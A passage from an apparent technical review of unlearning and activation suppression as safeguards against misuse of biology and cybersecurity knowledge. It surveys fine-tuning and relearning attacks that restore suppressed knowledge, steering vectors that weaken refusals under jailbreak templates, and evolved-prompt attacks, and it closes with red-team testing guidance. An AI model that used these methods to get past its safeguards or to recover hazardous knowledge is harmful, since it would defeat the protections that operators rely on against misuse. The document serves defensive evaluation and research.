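U is mainly the average value of the selected features on the target text. R measures how far the activations on the retain text have moved from the original model's. C measures the same thing at the last layer for 20 simple, harmless explanations of the topic, to keep the model's writing fluent. The constants α, β and γ balance the three terms.

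The table gives the biology results. The related questions come from high-school and college biology. A language model rated fluency on prompts about the topic, using a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | Related biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
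| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

CRISP lowered the hazard-related scores about as much as RMU did and preserved more of the models' knowledge of related biology. Testing related biology is a closer check on side effects than the history and geography questions used in earlier tests of SAE clamps. CRISP still made the models' writing worse, most of all in Llama. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered Llama's score from 40.95% to 29.38%.

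Ashuach and colleagues object to inference-time methods because anyone with access to the parameters can bypass or reverse them, and because the unwanted knowledge stays in the model. CRISP addresses the first objection because it has no separate step that a user could leave out. The second may also apply to CRISP, since training a feature's activation to stay low doesn't necessarily delete the facts behind it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist and leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work.

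### Fine-tuning the knowledge back

The obvious way to undo suppression in the weights is to train the model further. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried this on Zephyr-7B after RMU had cut its accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples of the hazardous text raised accuracy to 62.4%. Ten examples from the retain text, which excludes the hazardous material and so should not have retaught it, raised it to 61.6%. With 1,000 retain examples, accuracy recovered fully under all three suppression methods they tested.

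Someone with the weights can also recover the knowledge without training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and RMU models and removed the direction in which they differed at each layer, which raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights instead raised it to 54.0%.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text chosen to be related to the forgotten material without containing the answers. For WMDP, they used paragraphs of general background that a language model wrote from public articles. The quality score for the model's replies to 70 questions rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10. A quality score is weaker evidence about particular facts than an answer key, so their Harry Potter test is more convincing. They made a model forget the books, then trained it on passages with every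 sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model could again name Hermione Granger in answer to a question about her. The attack produced her name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more unlearning.

The retraining test turns this idea into a measurement. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split a set of independent facts into five parts of 157, made Llama 3 8B forget all of them, retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The recovery rate is

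(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

This rate was at least 88% for all three sets of facts learned in pretraining. It somewhat overstates the knowledge recovered, because it is a ratio of two scores that both include correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 57%, the ratio is 88%. If guessing alone would score 25%, the unlearned model is 32 points above chance and the original is 40 points above, so the ratio without guesses is 80%.

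Retraining on multiple-choice questions can also teach a model test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, so a model that learned to do this would seem to have recovered facts. But Deeb and Roger's conclusion doesn't depend on WMDP, because they found similar recovery for the dates of historical events, where the options are years and their length doesn't help identify the answer. They also retrained a model on some invented birthdays it had never learned, and it scored at most 31.2% on the others.

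If retraining on some facts fails to recover the others, the result is harder to interpret, because the method might have hidden each fact in a separate part of the model. Deeb and Roger built a partial example by training a model to hide some people's birthdays and keep other people's. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. Invented facts were sometimes much harder to recover. When the researchers added the birthdays by fine-tuning and then used ordinary unlearning, recovery rates for two of the three methods were below 35%, which is close to chance. Tests that use only invented facts, such as TOFU's questions about fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

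### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly confirm these results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods, including RMU, and found that fine-tuning models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten material recovered much of the rest. It also found that training on harmless data restored the target knowledge in most of the models.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the retraining test to Llama-3.1-8B and found a combination of three methods that resisted it much better. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the model's MLPs to point away from their original directions on the target text. CIR filters each training update to avoid changing directions that much other text shares. The third method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), is their own. The last column of the table shows how much of the accuracy lost to unlearning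 came back after retraining, measured in net points, which is rougher than counting valid flips.

| Study and model | Unlearning method | Fine-tuned on | Original → unlearned → fine-tuned | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, biology | RMU | 5 hazardous examples | 64.4% → 29.9% → 62.4% | 94% |
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, biology | RMU | 10 retain examples | 64.4% → 29.9% → 61.6% | 92% |
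| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, biology | RMU | 80% of the facts | 64.0% → 26.7% → 49.8% | 62% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 80% of the facts | 57.6% → 28.7% → 54.6% | 90% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 80% of the facts | 57.6% → 27.3% → 55.8% | 94% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 80% of the facts | 57.6% → 20.2% → 37.2% | 45% |
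| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 80% of the facts | 57.6% → 25.9% → 31.6% | 18% |

The best combination also barely lowered MMLU, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from CIR, since the model trained with MLP Breaking and MCU but without CIR still scored 52.0% after retraining.

A defence that resists one fine-tuning run may fail against a better-tuned one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known unlearning methods on WMDP biology. None prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Deeb and Roger found the same for a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning. The 2026 tests don't cover MCU, which came out later, so its low figure still needs checking against an attacker who searches learning rates as thoroughly.

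### Why unrelated text can bring it back

When fine-tuning on general biology restores answers about hazardous biology, it must be reversing whatever kept the model from using them.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directions along which a model's activations vary most. A few such directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes activations along these directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Using a linear approximation of training, they derive

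share of the change reversed along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose cT = 3. Along a direction with a variance of 1, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change, but along one with a variance of 0.01 it reverses only 3%. MCU therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the others. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text shares its main directions with the forgotten text, which is more plausible for general biology than for, say, computer code.

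Hu and colleagues emphasise associations between particular pieces of text. They trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, made it forget the pair, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model again produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test with seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, in 23% of tests with three repetitions, and in none with one. The unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them, so restoring the first also restored the second.

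The content of the fine-tuning text made a large difference in this experiment. The lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of female names and 9% for gibberish. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes the recovery of forgotten content to syntax. If that is right, harmless text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material might restore it more effectively than text on the same subject.

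Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences again. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how much a user who wants an explanation can recover.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the filtered models described earlier, whose pretraining data they had screened for text related to biological threats. Filtering removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, used less than 1% of the training computation, and caused no apparent loss of general ability.

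The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the material the filter was meant to exclude. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazard-related scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

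The 10,000-step attack still took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, so a well-resourced attacker could run a longer one. They would also need the hazardous text, and would be teaching the model new material instead of recovering what it knew. The models tested were fairly small, and the unfiltered version scored only about 50% on WMDP biology. A larger model might learn the missing material faster, or infer more of it from what it already knows.

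Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from research abstracts and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence they tested. A search tool could supply the same kind of text, although a user with that tool could also read it directly.

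This weakness suggests that suppression could be useful on models that only the operator runs. An activation edit can act on a concept whether it came from the weights or the prompt, so it might cover concepts supplied in the prompt, which filtering misses. Developers also can't apply filtering to a finished model without pretraining it again.

### Fine-tuning on the operator's servers

Hosted fine-tuning falls between these cases. The user can change the weights but can't run the model without the operator, who can keep the suppression switched on. However, an edit made for the original model may no longer work on the tuned one.

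Muhamed and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Dynamic SAE Guardrails. When the guardrail ran only after fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on WMDP biology rose slowly with each pass through the training data. The guardrail resisted the attack better than RMU did. Running it during fine-tuning as well extended the resistance through the seventh pass. Some of the rise in accuracy may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge, because the attacker trained on the test questions.

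Muhamed and colleagues argue that the guardrail lasts because fine-tuning barely changes the arrangement of a model's activations. That may be true of ordinary training but not of training designed to defeat the edit. A user could choose examples that teach the model to discuss the topic while the selected features stay inactive. The researchers think such attacks would be less effective through an interface, where the user can't see activations or gradients, but they did not test this.

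Evidence from a different behaviour, honesty, also suggests that directions can survive tuning. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B and used it to steer a copy trained on risky financial data. That training had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two versions of the steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, nearly as high as the 81.2% and 75.5% they reached on the model without that training.

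Herbster and colleagues were strengthening a behaviour, though, and nobody had designed the financial training to defeat their steering. A suppressed body of knowledge may also depend on many directions, and tuning could shift any of them. An operator can reduce this risk by finding the direction or features again in each tuned model, but this takes extra work for every customer.

A host can similarly reapply suppression in the weights after fine-tuning, but only if the host still controls those weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, and none withstood fine-tuning attacks. Reapplying the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights restored some of the effect, most of all with the paper's own method, K-FADE.

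## Whether suppression can serve as a safeguard against misuse

A safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. It has to make serious misuse less likely at a cost that legitimate users can bear. The argument that suppression can do this rests on five premises:

- The users of concern can reach the model only through text.
- The suppression covers the dangerous knowledge however a user asks for it.
- Whatever still leaks gives a malicious user little help.
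- Legitimate users lose little.
- The operator notices when the suppression fails.

Strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another. An operator who catches misuse quickly can tolerate more leaks, for example.

### Users who have only text

A company that keeps its weights private can also withhold steering controls and fine-tuning, so most of its users can interact with the model only through text. The main exception would be someone who steals the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model that share the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lifts some of them for approved users. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the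 weights. It does not believe that such states are prioritising this.

Stealing the weights would defeat both suppression and a classifier, because both run outside the weights, so the risk of theft gives an operator no reason to prefer one over the other. Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of developing a new biological weapon, so a state able to steal the weights could still benefit from the model, even if having its own experts means it needs the model less. The premise that attackers lack access to the weights is therefore reasonable for individuals and small groups, doubtful for states, and false for models with public weights.

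### Covering every way of asking

Experiments with rewording, with prompts found by search, and with recovering a concept while it is clamped all count against relying on suppression as a safeguard, since a concept can survive outside the features or direction that an operator edits. It is also hard to choose what to suppress. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic, to see how much it could help with biological weapons, praised its knowledge of the literature, its synthesis across fields and its support with planning. A clamp on virology features might leave much of that help in place.

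A defender of suppression can reply that blocking one essential step of a weapons project may be enough to stop it. Developers would then have less to suppress, but the safeguard would depend on reliably suppressing knowledge of that step and on the user being unable to find it elsewhere.

### How much a leak helps

Whether a leak matters depends on how many answers a malicious user needs. Suppose a project needs 20 separate answers, and the suppression lets each one through on 10% of attempts. A user who tries once for each answer has almost no chance of getting all 20. A user who makes 30 independent attempts at each has a 42% chance:

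(1 − 0.9³⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.42

Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that defeats the suppression once may also work for the other 19 answers. In that case, the user needs to find only one such wording. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on safeguards for its Astra model, describes automated red-teaming that searches for these wordings, known as universal jailbreaks.

The user also has to recognise a correct answer. Testers of Mythos 5's chemistry found that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, and that they could tell these apart only by deriving the quantities independently. A suppressed model that produces plausible wrong answers would make correct ones even harder to recognise. A novice may therefore be unable to use a correct answer that leaks through, though an expert could check it. Plausible wrong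 answers also put honest users at risk, because they may act on one without knowing that the operator's edit caused it.

### Knowledge that serves both vaccines and weapons

In virology, for example, it is hard to suppress dangerous knowledge without also hindering legitimate users. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus enters cells, how it spreads and which changes weaken it. Much of this knowledge would also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. An SAE feature that responds to the topic responds for both people, so suppressing it affects both. Finer features could separate vaccine production from virus reconstruction, but no feature of the subject matter can separate two people who need the same fact for different purposes.

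One of Anthropic's tests illustrates how beneficial and dangerous capabilities overlap. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The purpose was beneficial, yet Anthropic counts this exercise as its strongest piece of evidence that the model approaches the threshold for helping to develop new weapons. An edit that removed the dangerous capability could easily have removed this benefit too.

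Few experiments measure how much nearby harmless knowledge a model loses under suppression. CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school and college biology by only 2.7 points, but it trains the suppression into the weights. The main tests of SAE clamps on hazardous biology did not measure this loss.

Evidence on wider side effects is not encouraging. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on two Gemma-2 models. Every activation-steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than the best prompt also did more damage to the model's writing, abilities and safety. One strong method raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. These tests added concepts, so the figures may not apply to suppression. Herbster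 and colleagues found that steering only the tokens that needed correction preserved general abilities better than steering every token. However, they steered honesty and compassion, which are easier to separate from a body of facts than one part of virology is from another.

A gate limits the damage to requests that trigger it, but most of those requests will probably come from legitimate users. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the gate triggers on 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of the others. In a million requests, it triggers on 95 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it affects are harmless.

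Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that safeguards against misuse can also catch harmless requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches for biology by about 85% in testing. If the update let no dangerous requests through, at least that share of the earlier switches had been unnecessary. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results had triggered some of them.

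The consequences of a false alarm matter as much as its frequency. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, a classifier switched Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The user lost little because the weaker model was working normally. An activation edit triggered by a false alarm would instead impair the stronger model, and in some of the SAE experiments such edits produced gibberish.

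### Steering can change how often a model refuses

Suppression can also affect safeguards that the operator meant to keep. In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They added difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, then made 100 harmful requests with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Without a template, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

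The effect depends on how far a vector v overlaps with the refusal direction r. If r has length one, adding m times v changes the refusal component of an activation h by a fixed amount:

r·(h + mv) = r·h + m(r·v)

A vector of length 10 whose cosine with r is −0.3 lowers the component along r by 3 when m is 1, and the model becomes more willing to answer. This cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected one of the attacks in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. Vectors that pointed towards refusal had the opposite problem, and one of them sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

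For suppression the sign is reversed, because the operator subtracts a vector. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so the direction for a hazardous topic may well point partly towards refusal. Subtracting it would then make the model less likely to refuse the requests that worry the operator. The study tested only traits, so the size of this effect for hazardous knowledge is unknown.

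In August 2026, two of the researchers published a remedy. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, remove one direction q from the steering vector before using it:

v* = v − (q·v) q

An optimiser searches for the q that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, so q need not be the known refusal direction. The steered replies must stay close to those the original vector produced, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often. The table gives the average success rate of seven kinds of attack on models steered towards three traits.

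| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought attack success below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. On average, the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect. The refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous was at most 4.2 points higher than with the original vectors and at most 3.2 points higher than without steering. The gains held for three kinds of attack that the optimiser had not used.

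Removing q, the direction that weakens refusals, from the suppression vector v answers the objection well for personality traits. It is less certain to work for hazardous knowledge, where the direction that suppresses the topic may be nearly the same as q. Removing q leaves 95% of v's length when the cosine between them is 0.3, but only 44% when it is 0.9.

### Noticing failures

A classifier that blocks a request leaves a record the operator can investigate, but an activation edit that fails leaves no comparable sign, because the model just answers. A gate can record when it switches on, but it can't record the requests it misses, which most need attention.

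An operator can add separate monitoring. OpenAI describes offline abuse detection and a monitoring system that uses more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Users of Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger thezvi. Such records let an operator look for failures missed at the time. But a monitor that can recognise dangerous replies afterwards could often have blocked them immediately, so much of the protection would come from the monitor rather than from suppression.

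Operators also have to decide whether to tell users about an edit. Keeping it silent gives attackers less feedback, which makes it harder for them to find a prompt that gets around it. But honest users then can't report when it blocks a legitimate request, and those reports are one way operators learn that an edit is too broad.

### What each safeguard has to get right

Operators can choose among several safeguards, and each relies on a different judgement.

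| Safeguard | What it has to get right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation suppression | Changing everything in the activations that supports a dangerous answer, without spoiling other answers | The concept survives outside the edited directions or features |
| Refusal training | Judging from the conversation that an answer would be harmful | The user disguises the purpose |
| Input classifier | Detecting a dangerous request before the model answers | The user disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts |
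| Output classifier | Detecting dangerous content in the reply | The reply is in an unfamiliar form, or each part looks harmless alone |
| Vetted access | Deciding who may use the unrestricted model | An approved user misuses it, or someone takes over the account |

Suppression with a gate has to recognize misuse, as an input classifier does, and then also edit the activations correctly. If the gate works, the operator could instead block the request or send it to a weaker model. No prompt can recover the stronger model's extra abilities from the weaker model, because its weights never contained them.

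Suppression may be more useful for requests that mix harmless and dangerous material. Suppose a student asks the biology tutor for an overview of vaccine development, and a full answer would include one hazardous detail. A classifier that blocks the request denies the student the whole overview, whereas a precise edit could remove only that detail. Muhamed and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels while preserving its knowledge of an encyclopedia about the same world, which suggests that this precision is sometimes possible. To justify replacing a classifier, suppression would have to be this precise on hazardous biology, even when users try to undo it.

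Vetted access deals with dual use most directly because it depends on who the user is. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous user can get different answers to the same question, which no rule based only on the question can achieve. But vetted access also excludes people who have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

### What guards deployed models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in which software detects dangerous requests and blocks or redirects them. They combine this with refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Neither company describes using activation suppression to withhold dangerous knowledge in these fields.

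Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It protects against this with real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. Fable 5 has further classifiers that cover frontier biology research. The apps send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks them by default and gives a reason. Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons low but not negligible.

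Anthropic kept this design in later releases. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5, and a verification programme that relaxes them for approved life scientists. The classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. In its October summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have automated filters against weapons-related requests, and that Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit dual-use biology research.

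OpenAI's report on Astra describes layered safeguards for cybersecurity. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers are offline detection, limited access to the most advanced capabilities, and classifiers, some of which read the model's activations to detect abuse. Anthropic seems to do something similar. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, a probe in Claude Opus 5 screens activations for signs of cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier. These systems use the same internal signals as suppression but leave the activations unchanged, which is safer when the signal is imperfect because a mistake causes a false alarm rather than a corrupted answer.

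One deployed safeguard came closer to suppression. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in the original system card that the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the passage. In it, Anthropic said that it would limit the model through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", that users would not see this, and that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The passage doesn't establish that Anthropic used steering vectors, and the safeguard targeted AI development, not biology or cybersecurity.

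The next day, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had objected because users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. By then Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as flagged biology requests do.

The revised system card describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, although the released version did not increase the signs of distress that Anthropic had been tracking. The public dispute was about secrecy, so the safeguard's withdrawal is not evidence that it failed to limit the model. The prototypes' failures are evidence that weakening one ability in a model that reasons at length can disrupt the reasoning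 itself.

These documents come from two companies, and practice at Google, xAI or Meta may differ.

### What suppression adds to a classifier

An operator could use suppression as one layer among several, in which case it needs to stop only some of the attempts that the other layers miss. Suppose suppression alone stops 90% of attempts and a classifier alone stops 95%. The share that gets past both is

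P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(suppression fails, given that the classifier fails)

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of misuse attempts and suppression fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attempts get past both, a tenth as many as get past the classifier alone. If suppression fails on every attempt the classifier misses, 5% still get through and suppression has added nothing. In the best case, the two never fail on the same attempt and nothing gets through.

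These differences grow when a user keeps trying. The table assumes that the rates stay the same from one attempt to the next, and its last column also assumes that the operator closes an account after the classifier flags it ten times.

| Classifier misses that suppression also misses | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Success before the tenth flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.5% | 39% | 5% |
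| 50% | 2.5% | 92% | 23% |
| 100% (full overlap) | 5% | 99% | 40% |

Closing accounts makes a large difference even when the layers fail together, though less if a user can easily open new ones.

There is little direct evidence about how far such failures overlap. OpenAI reports a refusal rate for Astra but not the share of the remaining requests that its classifiers catch. The one-token changes reported by Li, Srinivas and colleagues are indirect evidence that the overlap is incomplete, since they suggest that a prompt that evades an SAE clamp might still trigger an activation classifier.

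There are also reasons to expect more overlap. A long story that dilutes the topic could evade both a gate and a classifier, especially if both average over the whole input. If the gate and the classifier read the same activations, one disguise may fool both. An attacker can also search for prompts that defeat all the layers together, so measuring overlap on a fixed list of attacks may underestimate it.

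One safeguard can also weaken another. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and subtracting a concept vector raises that to 25%. If the suppression then stops half of those, 12.5% still succeed, compared with 10% without it. The correction that Li and Kasneci propose could prevent this, but an operator would have to measure how often harmful requests get past the whole system with the suppression on and off.

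## How a red team should test suppression

A red team attacks a system with its operator's permission to find weaknesses before hostile users do. When it tests suppression, the order of the steps matters because each step rules out a possible explanation for the later results.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| State the user's access, the harm and the result that counts as failure | Testing the wrong attacker, or moving the target afterwards |
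| Test the model without suppression | Crediting the edit for ignorance the model already had |
| Test the suppressed model on plain questions | Counting an answer the edit never blocked as a recovery |
| Attack with increasing effort | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence |
| Report success against effort, with benign performance at the same settings | Passing an edit that works only by damaging the model |

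### What to settle before the first attack

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step guide for developers, begins with writing down what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions about them. For the biology tutor, the requirement might be that a user with no training in virology and only a chat window can't get working help with reconstructing a virus. Without such a statement, a red team could defeat the edit by countersteering, and the operator could reply that no customer can access the activations.

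The statement should also include the attacker's budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a hypothetical developer. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only projects on which the novice spends more than two weeks.

The Institute also asks developers to list every safeguard they plan to use, and accepts evidence about single components or the whole system. A red team should collect both kinds of evidence for suppression, because if a classifier blocks every attack, a whole-system test doesn't measure how well the edit that suppresses the concept holds up.

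The red team should next confirm that the unsuppressed model has the knowledge. Clymer and colleagues compare the protected assistant with a version trained to answer every request, which matters because an ordinary chat model may refuse questions it could answer. In their TOFU audit, Chen and colleagues dropped the questions that the model got wrong before unlearning. This left only 16 questions for one set of forgotten authors and 80 for a larger set, so the check can shrink a test considerably.

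The team then asks the suppressed model each of the same questions several times, because a single sampled reply may miss an answer that the model often gives. The team measures recovery on the questions the model no longer answers, which are the valid flips.

### Why clean tests mislead

A clean test uses plain questions, with no attempt to get round the defence. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues showed that such a test can reveal little. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods that change the model's weights to make it forget two of them.

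Forget Quality, the measure used when there is no attack, compares how the model answers questions about the forgotten authors with how a model trained without them does. A score near 1 means the two behave alike. For the attack, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

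| Unlearning method | Forget Quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect clean score, yet the attack succeeded nearly as often as on the model without unlearning. Even simply asking for a full factual answer succeeded on 77.5% to 82.5% of the questions. An evaluator who had read a sample of replies to such requests would have seen the problem before trying more sophisticated attacks.

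Success rates need to be read with care because the automatic judge can be wrong. One of the researchers labelled ten replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts in seven cases. In one disagreement, the reply said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, while the reference answer said a florist and a game developer. The reply still scored 0.739, which may reflect its sentence pattern, since it repeated 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order. In another disagreement, the reply revealed the fact but scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

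Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores correlate with word overlap (0.924) across 1,280 replies. This is weak support for the judge's accuracy, because a wrong answer in the right sentence pattern would get a misleading score on both measures. The ten replies don't establish its accuracy either, because the researchers picked them by hand to cover every method and style. Even in a random sample, agreement on 7 of 10 replies would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

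The comparison also lacks attack results for a model that never learned about the two authors. Such a model could still get some answers right, because they are easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovered knowledge is that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model might guess from his name. The baseline model's success rate would show how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% attack success came from guessing and lenient scoring.

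Plain questions translated into seven other languages drew out answers only 2.95% of the time. But the researchers scored replies by word overlap with reference answers, and no reply to a question in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese passed. If the reference answers were in English, even correct replies in those languages could have failed.

### Evolved prompts

The attack in that study came from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, February 2026). A language model writes many variants of a question, a judge scores the replies, and the search keeps the best variants and rewrites them, trying up to 4,220 prompts per question. Rybak and colleagues compared this with asking the plain question once and with sampling 1,000 replies without improving the prompt. They used 400 TOFU questions on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 WMDP biology questions on Llama-3-8B. IdkDPO and IdkNLL, two of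 the methods in the table, train a model to say that it doesn't know.

| Test and unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | Evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| TOFU, NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |
| WMDP biology, IdkNLL | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| WMDP biology, NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| WMDP biology, SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |

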